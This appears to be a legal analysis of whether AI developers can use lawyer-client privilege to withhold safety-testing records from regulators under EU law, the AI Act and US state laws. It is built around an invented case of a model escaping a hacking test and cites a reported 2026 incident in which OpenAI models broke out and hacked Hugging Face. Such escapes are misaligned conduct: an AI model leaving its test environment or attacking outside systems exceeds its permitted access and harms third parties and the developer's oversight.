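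One dispute is about how many member states protect in-house advice. The officials counted five that do so in competition investigations: Belgium, Hungary, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal. The Association of Corporate Counsel, an organisation of more than 48,000 in-house lawyers, claims in *ACC Files Application to Intervene in European General Court Case* (2026) that the number of EU countries recognising in-house privilege has more than doubled in 15 years. Neither claim shows that most member states protect in-house advice, and both may be true, since a country can protect it in a civil lawsuit but not against its competition authority.

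The officials also maintain that the count does not matter, because the Court based its ruling on the nature of employment. Arthur Cox's *EU competition law investigations* (2025) quotes their view that this "point of principle is not liable to change". This is hard to reconcile with what the judges did. They derived the privilege from a comparison of national laws in 1982, and in 2010 they compared those laws again before deciding that the situation had not changed enough to justify a new rule. They would have had no reason to repeat the comparison if it could not affect the result.

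Companies once notified agreements to the Commission and waited for clearance, but since Regulation 1/2003 they have had to judge for themselves whether they are complying. The critics' best argument, made by Goodwin, is that the Commission can seize the analysis this requires. The officials answer that Akzo came after the regulation and rejected similar arguments. That only partly answers Goodwin, because the judges decided that the regulation did not require equal treatment of in-house lawyers and said little about whether equal treatment would improve compliance.

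The EU's AI Act similarly requires the makers of the most capable models to assess the risks of their own models, and somebody in the company has to decide whether an assessment is good enough. Goodwin's complaint that privilege is now for companies that can afford outside lawyers has some force for a small developer, but much less for Anthropic or OpenAI, which can quickly get advice from a Brussels law firm.

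Each side points to the other's lack of evidence about how in-house privilege affects compliance. The officials say there is no evidence that companies comply better where in-house advice is privileged. Goodwin asks for examples of cartels that in-house privilege has hidden in the five countries that allow it. These questions are difficult to settle with the available evidence, because a cartel that privilege hid successfully would not appear in any record, and neither would an infringement that a frank in-house memo prevented.

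The officials' individual cases are more useful. *Competition Policy Brief*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that welcomes the officials' conclusions, lists two cases in which in-house files proved valuable. The Commission relied on documents from in-house lawyers at the drug maker Teva, who had helped design an anticompetitive strategy. In a Spanish investigation of the drug maker Merck Sharp & Dohme, important evidence came from the in-house legal director's handwritten notes, almost the same kind of record as Document E.

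Hausfeld also describes two American cases of abuse. A court found that Google had trained its staff to add in-house lawyers to written communications, and another found that Amazon had wrongly labelled business documents as privileged. Goodwin draws the opposite conclusion from these cases because the courts noticed the abuse and rejected the claims. That is a fair point, but these were large lawsuits in which well-funded opponents had good reason to contest the labels. A regulator with a small staff might contest fewer of them.

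The officials, as quoted by Hogan Lovells, also call an in-house lawyer's closeness to the business a "double-edged sword" because it gives the lawyer detailed knowledge but may make it harder to oppose a doubtful plan. Their own rule adds another difficulty, because even the soundest in-house compliance advice can become evidence against a company that did not follow it, according to Bird & Bird's *No wAI out*. An in-house lawyer at an AI developer who thinks a release would be unlawful therefore has a good reason to say so aloud rather than in writing, and executives can ignore a spoken warning more easily.

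Goodwin proposes a limited privilege, for bar members only, that covers legal advice but not business strategy, with an exception for fraud and review by courts or regulators. This would remove the worst cases, but someone would still have to separate legal advice from commercial material in each lawyer's inbox. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Dashes Hope for Expanded Role for In-house Counsel* (2025) quotes the officials as expecting this to make investigations "lengthier and more cumbersome". The present rule is crude, but an inspector can apply it by looking up a document's author in the staff directory.

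### A broader right, for outside lawyers

While Commission officials were defending Akzo, the Court of Justice was expanding lawyers' protection on a different legal basis. Case C-694/20 (2022) concerned tax rules under which a lawyer who relied on professional secrecy had to notify the other advisers on a cross-border arrangement of their duty to report it. The Flemish bar objected that this disclosed the lawyer's involvement. The Court agreed, relying on Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and communications. It held that this protection applies to legal advice as well as defence, and covers both the content of the advice and the fact that a client sought it.

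Case C-432/23 (2024) arose when Luxembourg's tax authority ordered a law firm to hand over its files on company-law advice to a client. The Court held that legal advice has the same protection in every branch of law. Freshfields' *Between Akzo and the Charter* describes these judgments as moving privilege from a procedural safeguard towards a constitutional right, and criticises the officials for barely discussing them.

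These cases certainly weaken the defence condition. HSF Kramer thinks that regulatory and commercial legal advice should now be protected in competition cases too, although one of the cases came from tax law and the officials treated it as a tax case in a footnote. For an AI developer, this would remove most of the doubt about whether Document C, the law firm's letter, is protected if the firm wrote it before any investigation began.

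Goodwin goes further and claims that the Charter reasoning removes the distinction between outside and in-house lawyers. This seems wrong, or at least premature. Both cases were about independent lawyers, and the Court based the protection on their fundamental role in a democratic society, which includes giving independent advice to anyone who needs it. In-house lawyers don't have that role in the same way, because they advise one client. A future court could extend the right to them, but the passages Goodwin relies on support Akzo's first premise more than its critics' arguments.

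### Countries that protect in-house advice

In American law, it matters little whether a lawyer is employed by the client. Upjohn's general counsel took part in the investigation whose files the Supreme Court protected. In the KBR case, the company's legal department ran the inquiry without outside lawyers, and the D.C. Circuit held that this did not matter. Judges do look closely at what in-house lawyers were doing at the time, because those lawyers often give business advice, and refuse protection when business advice was the real subject.

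England has treated employed lawyers like those in private practice for privilege purposes since at least the early 1970s, and Akzo did not change this, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Are In-House Lawyers Privileged?* Irish law also protects in-house lawyers' advice. Arthur Cox explains that a Dublin company's in-house advice is therefore privileged if the Irish competition authority investigates, but not if the European Commission does. The same split applies in Belgium to members of the Institute of Company Lawyers, and Van Bael & Bellis advise them to write as though they had no privilege.

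Switzerland also protects in-house lawyers' files, but only in civil lawsuits. Since January 2025, its Civil Procedure Code has let a company refuse to produce documents about its legal department's work if the work is typical of a lawyer's and a qualified lawyer heads the department. That lawyer can be qualified abroad, so a general counsel from California might meet the requirement. The rule does not protect the files from Swiss criminal prosecutors or from regulators acting under administrative law.

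France's reform is more ambitious and more heavily qualified. French in-house lawyers cannot belong to the bar, so Parliament protected certain documents instead of extending the bar's professional secrecy to the people who write them. Supporters in the Assemblée nationale asked how a company's internal warning systems could work if its own lawyers censored themselves. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, had struck out an earlier version as unrelated to the bill that contained it. Parliament adopted the present text on 14 January 2026, and the court's *Décision n° 2026-900 DC du 18 février 2026* (2026) upheld it with binding reservations on its interpretation. The text became Law 2026-122 on 23 February.

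AFJE's *Confidentialité des consultations des juristes d’entreprise*, a summary by the French association of in-house lawyers, sets out the conditions:

- the author has an employment contract with the company, training in professional ethics, and either a master's degree in law or a year less of study plus eight years in a legal department;
- the document is a personalised legal opinion or piece of advice, based on applying a rule of law;
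- it is addressed only to the management of the company or its group;
- it carries a label identifying it as a confidential consultation by an in-house lawyer.

The protection applies in civil, commercial and administrative matters, but the company cannot invoke it in criminal or tax cases. Morgan Lewis' *French Constitutional Council Validates Law on Confidentiality* (2026) says the law will be enforceable no later than the first day of the twelfth month after promulgation, which means 1 February 2027, and that a decree will supply the details.

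The French competition authority had long opposed any such protection, fearing that it would hinder inspections. The new law applies to those inspections because they are not criminal or tax proceedings, and it will matter most there. *Legal privilege* (2026), by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a union of lawyers in private practice, objects that Parliament has sacrificed independence to business secrecy and given companies a new form of secrecy to use against their own employees in labour courts. Private practitioners have a stake in this, since they stand to lose some work to in-house departments, but the labour-court example is serious, because an employee dismissed after raising a safety concern would want to see the sort of opinion that the law now covers.

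Document E would gain little protection, because a lawyer's rough notes are hardly a finished consultation and they carry no label. Even a proper opinion would have to stay with management, although engineers most need to read advice about an escaped model. Using outside lawyers would give a company little more protection, because France exempts their advice from seizure in a criminal search only when it serves the defence.

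### Broadcom and American lawyers

None of these national reforms binds the Commission. A pending case, T-280/26, concerns whether the Commission should give any weight to American privilege. Broadcom, an American chipmaker, and its subsidiary VMware brought the case against the Commission. Broadcom bought VMware, which makes virtualisation software, in 2023, and European trade groups complained about its new licensing terms. According to Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware*, the Commission sent the companies a formal request for information on 26 February 2026, covering every relevant document that EU law did not protect, including documents privileged elsewhere.

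Broadcom asked the Commission in March to exclude everything privileged in the United States. The Commission agreed, "exceptionally" and for that stage of the investigation, not to require legal advice from outside lawyers, wherever they had qualified, but it still wanted the in-house communications. Broadcom and VMware asked the General Court to annul the request and to suspend it in the meantime.

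The court refused the suspension on 3 August 2026. It held that confidentiality of legal communications is a concept of EU law, and that EU law would not apply uniformly if other countries' privilege rules decided the matter. It also rejected the objection that the documents were outside the EU. The Commission may investigate conduct abroad that has an immediate and substantial effect on the EU market, so it must be able to ask companies abroad for information about that conduct. The companies had not shown that handing over documents under compulsion would destroy their privilege in the United States, where plaintiffs might then ask for the same documents.

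This was an order on interim relief, and the main action is still undecided. Broadcom appealed within two weeks (Crofts 2026, *Broadcom takes fight over protecting US legal advice to top EU court*). In November the court allowed the Association of Corporate Counsel to intervene (Gorman 2026, *ACC Joins Broadcom's EU Fight Over Cross-Border Privilege*). The association's lawyers come from the Paris office of Jones Day, whose Munich office the prosecutors searched in 2017. Broadcom will need to show that the Court's reasons for distrusting an employed lawyer's independence are weaker for American lawyers, and nothing in *Akzo* suggests that they are. Broadcom's arguments about jurisdiction and respect for foreign law are newer, but the order rejected those too.

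It is less settled whether EU privilege covers advice from American outside lawyers. Linklaters' *Commission's document reach is global while privilege has limits* explains that the Commission left their advice out as a matter of international courtesy, without conceding that it was privileged. An independent partner in San Francisco fits the reasoning of AM & S but lacks the European licence it requires, and no EU court has decided whether the reasoning or the licence requirement prevails. According to Linklaters, the Commission's case teams have sometimes let companies withhold even non-EU in-house advice, so whether a company can withhold a document may depend on who is running the investigation.

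### Notes in California, a regulator in Brussels

Suppose the company in the invented case is an American AI developer with its legal team in California, and the Commission's AI Office demands Document E under the AI Act. Akzo was a competition case, so it does not directly settle the question under the AI Act. But the judges based their reasoning on the nature of employment, not on anything specific to cartels, and Baker McKenzie's *European Union Competition Investigations* describes EU privilege as traditionally applying to any criminal or sanctioning proceedings that an EU institution conducts. The AI Office's work can lead to fines from the Commission, so a company should expect the same rule until a court decides otherwise.

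EU law protects an internal document that only reports an outside lawyer's advice, or one written exclusively to request it. A single page of notes may therefore contain both protected and unprotected lines.

| What the notes record | United States | European Commission | Irish authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The in-house lawyer's own advice on whether the company must report the escape | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
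| Advice from an outside firm's EEA-qualified lawyer | Protected | Protected if the notes only report it | Protected |
| Advice from a San Francisco law firm | Protected | Uncertain; depends on the Commission's goodwill | Protected |
| Questions prepared solely for an EEA-qualified outside lawyer | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A view on whether the release is worth the commercial risk | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |

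The third row may surprise an American developer more than the first. Its lawyers will have put important advice in a letter from an outside firm, but the European Commission may still be able to obtain Documents C and D if nobody at that firm is qualified in the EEA. English solicitors have had the same problem since Britain left the EU. The usual remedy is to involve an EEA-qualified lawyer early and have that lawyer give the advice, rather than just sign a letter someone else wrote.

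Most of the argument would be about the last row, even in America, because an AI company's lawyers do more than answer legal questions. Many of the rules they apply are about risk. Whether an escape is a "serious incident" under the AI Act depends on what harm it caused, and whether the company has kept a published promise to test for dangerous abilities depends on what the tests measured. A lawyer has to form a view on the engineering to answer either question. The same lawyer may also draft the public account of the incident, negotiate the testing firm's contract and attend the meeting that sets the release date.

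Suppose the notes include a recommendation to postpone the release for two weeks because the test environment is still faulty and a second escape would be difficult to explain to a regulator. That recommendation combines legal advice about the regulator, an engineering judgement about the environment and commercial advice about the date. An American judge would ask about its purpose and could reasonably protect it, whereas the Commission would not need to consider its purpose. Mr S.'s work as competition coordinator counted against him in 2010, and a lawyer who helps decide when a model is ready for release is at least as involved in the business.

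A company can reduce the confusion by having someone outside the legal department decide on releases and by asking its lawyers for written answers to specific questions. This would strengthen its claim to privilege in the United States and leave the engineering judgement in a file the regulator can read. The drawback is that a lawyer who is in the room when engineers describe the escape is more likely to notice that the law requires a report. In Brussels, the in-house lawyer's answers would still not be privileged, so a developer that wants protection there has to send the legal question to an outside lawyer, often in the last days before release, when the people who know the answer are busiest.

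## What a regulator may demand regardless of privilege

A regulator can sometimes get information without defeating a privilege claim, by asking the company for the underlying facts, demanding records that a law obliges the company to make or keep, or using a statute that overrides privilege. Few statutes override privilege, and the EU's AI Act does not. But the Act requires developers to write down much of what a safety evaluation contains, and it lets the European Commission test a model itself if those documents are not enough.

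### Facts a company owes its regulator

In October 2019 a consultant found hackers in the systems of LifeLabs, which runs medical laboratories across Canada. They had been there for over a year and had copied the health data of millions of people, and LifeLabs paid to get it back. Customers started class actions, and the privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia investigated together. When they asked what the company had learned from its consultants, it claimed privilege over the consultants' reports and over any information in them. The Ontario Divisional Court's *LifeLabs LP v Information and Privacy Commr Ontario* (2024) lists five sets of disputed documents:

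- the security firm's report on how the attack happened;
- emails between a cyber-intelligence firm and the attackers;
- the company's own analysis of whose health information the breach had affected, made so that it could notify those people, as Ontario's health privacy law requires;
- its answers to the commissioners' questions, sent through its lawyers;
- a Deloitte report that it submitted to the commissioners in support of its case.

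The last three seem very unlikely to have been confidential legal communications, because the company needed the analysis to meet a statutory duty and sent the answers and the Deloitte report to the regulator.

The commissioners rejected all five claims in June 2020, and the court upheld their decision in April 2024. Justice Janet Leiper held that the commissioners' duty to inquire and the company's duty to respond do "not permit a claim of litigation privilege over facts obtained through its lawyers", as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *The limits of privilege in cyber investigations*, even if the same facts might matter in the class actions. LifeLabs had already complied with the commissioners' orders and was fighting only the publication of their report, according to Ontario IPC's *LifeLabs to appeal court’s decision*. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed LifeLabs' attempt to block publication,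 and the commissioners released the report, according to their announcement on Newswire.ca.

Upjohn left the American tax agency to gather the facts by questioning employees. LifeLabs goes further, because a company with a legal duty to answer must gather the facts itself, including those it learned through its lawyers. This helps the regulator when a law firm orders an evaluation that no employee watches. If the regulator has a right to ask whether the model got out, the company must answer, even if it found out from Document B, the testing firm's report.

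The ruling has a weakness for that purpose, however, because the commissioners had found that the facts LifeLabs wanted to protect were also available from unprivileged sources. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner, for example, had already published an account of the missing security patch that let the attackers in, including that the only notice of it went to a developer's junk mail. Leiper's words are broad enough to cover a fact that appears only in a privileged report, but she did not have to decide such a case.

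### Records the law requires

Under the "required records" doctrine in American law, people cannot use the Fifth Amendment to withhold records that a regulatory scheme requires them to keep. The doctrine dates from a 1948 Supreme Court case about a fruit wholesaler's sales records under wartime price controls. Lawyer-client privilege hardly needs a similar exception, because a company would have kept legally required records even without a lawyer, and documents it writes for a regulator to read were never confidential.

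The KBR case can be reconciled with this. Defence regulations required KBR's investigation and the D.C. Circuit still protected it, but those regulations did not require KBR to draw up a particular document and hand it over on request. A duty to document settles, mostly in the regulator's favour, who writes the report and why, which a duty to investigate leaves open. The exact wording of an AI law therefore matters a good deal.

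### A law that overrides privilege has to be explicit

Legislatures can abolish privilege for a particular purpose, but courts in England and Canada will not assume that they have. The leading English case is *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), in which a tax inspector used a general power to demand documents from the bank Morgan Grenfell, including legal advice on whether a tax avoidance scheme the bank marketed would work. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the demand. Lord Hoffmann called privilege a fundamental human right, which general words in a statute do not displace. Parliament has to override it expressly or by necessary implication, and Lord Hobhouse said an implication is not necessary merely because it would have been sensible for Parliament to include it.

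The test is hard but not impossible to pass. In 2009 the House of Lords held that a statute on covert surveillance let the authorities listen in on detainees' consultations with their lawyers, although the statute did not mention privilege.

The Supreme Court of Canada has been at least as strict. A former employee suing the University of Calgary for wrongful dismissal asked for the records it held about her. The university withheld some as privileged, and a delegate of Alberta's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce them. The statute required public bodies to give the commissioner records despite "any privilege of the law of evidence". In 2016 the majority held that this wording did not override privilege between lawyer and client, because that privilege had grown from a rule of evidence into a substantive right. Justice Suzanne Côté wrote that only language that is "clear, explicit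 and unequivocal" can set that privilege aside, as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *SCC decision reaffirms protection of solicitor-client privilege*. She contrasted Alberta's statute with British Columbia's, which does reach privileged records, according to Young Anderson's *The SCC Protects Solicitor-Client Privilege from Disclosure to the OIPC in Alberta* (2016). On the same day, in a case about the insurer Aviva, the court extended this protection to litigation privilege, according to *Supreme Court of Canada confirms robust protection* by Burkett, Lussier and Feasby.

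These rulings bear on whether, in Korea, an agency's general power to demand documents counts as a special provision that overrides the new privilege. An English or Canadian judge would say it does not. American law has a similar default, since the Supreme Court said in Upjohn that a tax summons remains subject to the traditional privileges.

Regulators sometimes answer that the client loses nothing because they will keep the papers secret. The English Court of Appeal rejected a version of this argument in *Sports Direct* (2020). The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, was investigating Grant Thornton's audit of the retailer Sports Direct and demanded documents from the retailer, which withheld some as privileged. A High Court judge had accepted that giving them to the regulator for a confidential investigation of somebody else would not infringe the retailer's privilege,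 but the Court of Appeal held that the privilege belonged to the client and that it made no difference that the regulator was investigating the auditor. Sports Direct lost on another point, because the judges held, much as the US Supreme Court had in *Fisher*, that attaching existing documents to an email to a lawyer does not make them privileged.

In England, an AI regulator could not get Document C, the law firm's letter, just by promising to keep it confidential. It would need a statute that expressly gave it access to legal advice, and legislators would have to defend that power publicly.

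### What the AI Act makes developers write down

The AI Act relies mainly on required records. Under Article 53, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how the model was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

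Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting" adversarial testing (red teaming). They must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and record and report serious incidents. An annex to the Act requires a detailed description of how they evaluated the model, with the criteria, measurements and results. Developers write this description themselves, so they choose what to emphasise, and it does not include the raw logs.

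These duties make it awkward for a developer with such a model to claim privilege over Document B. If the company relies on the testing firm's hacking exercises as the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, it has to document them for the AI Office, and it can't also say that it ordered the report only to get legal advice. If it says the report was purely for its lawyers, it needs another evaluation to comply with Article 55, and it has to document that one. Either way, the AI Office should receive a proper account of some adversarial test of the model. The company could still withhold a privileged report with worse results than the documented one, but it would then knowingly be giving the regulator an incomplete description of its model's risks.

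Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories promise to give the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time of release, redacted only where national security law requires. The code makes no exception for privilege, but signatories have to provide outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict confidentiality clause in the law firm's contract with the testing firm may therefore keep Document B out of the safety report. The results would still fall under Article 55 if the company relied on them.

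The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act with its July 2026 amendments. In the invented case, the company is about to release its model. If it goes ahead, its documentation has to cover the tests it ran beforehand. If the escape alarms the company and it abandons the model, the Commission probably can't use the Act to find out what happened. Regulators might therefore never have a right to see the most alarming evaluations.

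### What is "necessary" under Article 91

*Article 91* lets the European Commission request additional information beyond the required records if it is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. Raw logs would normally count as additional information.

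The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before EU regulators. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The topics included independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so the Commission has already asked about the kind of work that produces Document B. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

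Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request, but Article 91 requires the developer of a model to "supply the information requested". Fines for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The word "necessary" is probably a loose limit. EU competition law uses the same word for the Commission's information requests, and the courts ask only whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, at the time of the request, that the material would help it establish an infringement. The courts have been stricter about the reasons the Commission gives. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the request described the suspected infringement too vaguely. A request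 for the logs of one named set of hacking exercises would easily meet both standards.

A letter from a developer's lawyers warning of a duty to report can be necessary to the Commission's investigation, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements and such a letter is good evidence of intent. The developer might argue that the letter is never necessary, since the Commission can judge compliance from the logs and needs no one else's legal opinion. That is plausible if the only question is compliance with Article 55. I therefore expect the word "necessary" to exclude irrelevant papers and not much else, which leaves privilege as the main protection for Document C.

 

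Article 91 also lets lawyers answer on a developer's behalf, but the developer stays fully responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. An answer written for the Commission is not a confidential message from lawyer to client, and LifeLabs failed when it claimed privilege over similar answers. In competition cases, the EU courts also let a company refuse to admit an infringement, but it must still answer factual questions and hand over existing documents. The same rule should apply to AI Act requests, since these can also lead to fines. The Commission could then ask in how many runs the model reached the open internet, but could not demand an admission that the company's testing broke the law.

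### Testing the model without the report

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. A privilege claim can't prevent this, because a model is not a communication with a lawyer.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what access the European Commission can ask for. This includes the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using the model, and to have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company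 can't see which tests the officials run.

A new test is a reasonable substitute for a withheld report only when the behaviour is common. Suppose the model escaped in 5 of the company's 10,000 runs. If the Commission repeated the test 1,000 times under the same conditions, it would have a 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%, chance of seeing at least one escape. It would need roughly 6,000 runs for a 95% chance. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved more than a day of work, so that would be a lot of testing. With the company's logs, officials could go straight to the five runs, see what led up to each escape and recreate those conditions.

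The escape may also have depended on a fault in the company's own network, which the Commission will presumably try not to reproduce. Its test could show whether the model looks for a way to escape, but not whether the company's network had such a fault.

The Commission also needs people who can do the work. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays reporting by the German technology site Heise, the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer, or with any other developer, in the previous 12 months. Such contracts would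 count against the firm that wrote Document B and many of the few other firms with the right skills.

The Commission has some leverage over a developer that withholds its findings. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. This gives a company whose logs would ease the Commission's concerns a strong reason to produce them quickly.

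### Inspections at the company's offices

The Act originally gave the Commission no power to search AI developers' offices. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added that power in Article 75a, but for AI systems and not for models as such. The power covers products that a company or corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Some systems are exempt, including some that law enforcement authorities provide.

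Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy books and data on any medium, seal rooms and records, and ask staff for explanations on the spot. They may need a national judge's authorisation first. The AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check its compliance, which would stop it from deleting logs. A company that refuses an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

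Document D, the copy of the letter on the safety chief's laptop, is most likely to reach the AI Office through an inspection. A written request gives the company time to sort its papers, but inspectors who copy a laptop in a Dublin office take everything on it, including the letter. The letter would also be relevant to the model underneath the chatbot, and the AI Office could probably use it in a case about that model even if the inspection was of the chatbot. Article 75a limits the use of collected material to the purposes of the AI Act, but those include the rules on general-purpose models.

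The power to enter premises stops at the EU's borders, so it doesn't extend to offices in California, but the AI Office can still inspect remotely and send written requests to an American developer.

### No clause on privilege

Neither Articles 75a to 75d nor Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 mentions legal privilege. Article 75d, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 75d*, guarantees companies the rights of defence and access to the AI Office's file, and protects business secrets, but does not cover correspondence with lawyers. The regulation requires companies to identify their business secrets and justify each claim, but this governs who may see a document once the Commission has it.

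In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules to carry out Articles 75c and 75d. According to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), the Commission says the rules cover access to the file, procedural safeguards and limitation periods, and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. They are unlikely to include a rule on privilege, because Article 75d authorises detailed rules only on access to the file and the disclosure of information from it. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information and equal treatment on time limits.

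Privilege can apply even without an express clause, as the regulation on competition inspections had none when the Court of Justice recognised privilege in AM & S. The AI Act gives a court more grounds for recognising it, since under a recital to the July amendments the AI Office must comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights when using its new powers. The Charter right that the Court relied on in the Flemish bar's case also binds the Commission when it sends requests under Article 91.

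The AI Office probably can't demand to see a letter of advice from an independent lawyer qualified in the EEA, but under *Akzo* it probably can demand in-house legal advice. The remaining gap is mostly procedural. The AI Office has no established procedure of its own for documents whose privileged status a company disputes, so it would have to borrow the one competition inspectors use.

European law also restrains legislators more than English law does. The UK Parliament can override privilege in sufficiently clear words, but the EU legislature is bound by the Charter, which allows limits on a right only if they are necessary and proportionate. In the Flemish case, the Court struck down a duty that the legislature had explicitly imposed. If the EU added an explicit override to the AI Act for safety evaluations, companies would challenge it, and the Commission would have to explain why the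 logs and its own tests were not enough.

### Reporting duties in American states

American states have mostly asked developers to publish summaries. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of that risk, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

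SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The invented escape, in which a model slips out of a hacking exercise and harms nobody, probably doesn't qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

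Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The list does not include legal privilege, and treating privilege as compliance with other laws would be hard to justify, because privilege allows a client to withhold information but does not require it to. A developer hardly needs the exception, though, because it can write the summary without quoting its lawyers. The duty to keep the unredacted version for five years may be more useful to a regulator, because it makes that version a required record. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published only its reassuring results while its law firm held worse ones would run a serious risk of violating it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

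New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law closely follows California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It does not make privilege a ground for redaction either.

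The duty that New York dropped, to keep records that let somebody else repeat a test, would have been the most useful one against a privilege claim. Such records are close to Document A, the raw logs, whereas the developer chooses what goes into a summary. Neither state law gives its regulator anything like the powers in Article 92, so a state official who doubts a summary would need a subpoena for the evidence behind it, and an American subpoena cannot compel disclosure of privileged papers.

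### Required, factual or protected

The table sorts the five documents as the AI Office would encounter them under the AI Act, assuming the company releases the model and the model poses systemic risk.

| Document | What the Act requires | Facts the AI Office can ask for | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: raw logs and scores | Results and methods, in the technical documentation | Everything else, including the logs | Nothing |
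| B: testing firm's report | Results, if the company relies on the test to meet Article 55 | What the model did in the firm's runs | The report itself, if the company wanted it solely for an outside EEA lawyer's advice |
| C: law firm's letter | Nothing | The events that the letter discusses | The letter, if an independent EEA-qualified lawyer wrote it |
| D: same letter, on the laptop | Nothing | Same as C | Same as C |
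| E: in-house lawyer's notes | Nothing | The events that the notes record | Only lines that report an outside EEA lawyer's advice or prepare a request for it |

The entry for the facts in B is the least certain. The AI Office can ask the company what the model did, and under the reasoning in LifeLabs the company would have to answer even if it knew only from the privileged report, but no EU court has decided that point. The answer would be the company's own summary, perhaps a few paragraphs drawn from thousands of pages, and the AI Office could not check it against the report. The AI Office could ask for the testing firm's logs, which record the model's behaviour and not anyone's advice, but the company would probably argue that they are part of the same privileged work. If the AI Office lost that argument, it would have to run the exercises again.

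## Who decides a disputed claim, and what disclosure costs

When a company claims privilege over a document, its own lawyers decide first, and often nobody checks their decision. The regulator gets a short description of each withheld document and has to decide from it whether to challenge the claim in court. A company can choose to show the regulator a privileged document, but in most American courts it then loses the right to withhold that document from anyone who is suing it.

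### The demands of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several American authorities then demanded documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI in August, contains 16 requests. One is for every document relating to the intrusion or the testing that led to it. Another is for all material on current or past evaluations that prompt OpenAI's models to attempt advanced hacking, and a third is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. The subpoena covers documents in the company's "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are and whoever wrote them. It would therefore cover a report like Document B, the testing firm's report on the escaped model, even if OpenAI's law firm held the only copy.

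California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) presents it as part of a wider investigation of the company's security incidents and does not list the subpoena's questions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, its equivalent of a subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to Axios reporting relayed in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FTC wants marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, so it will want to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. It also planned to question executives and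 to send demands to outside AI organisations, which could include firms that test models.

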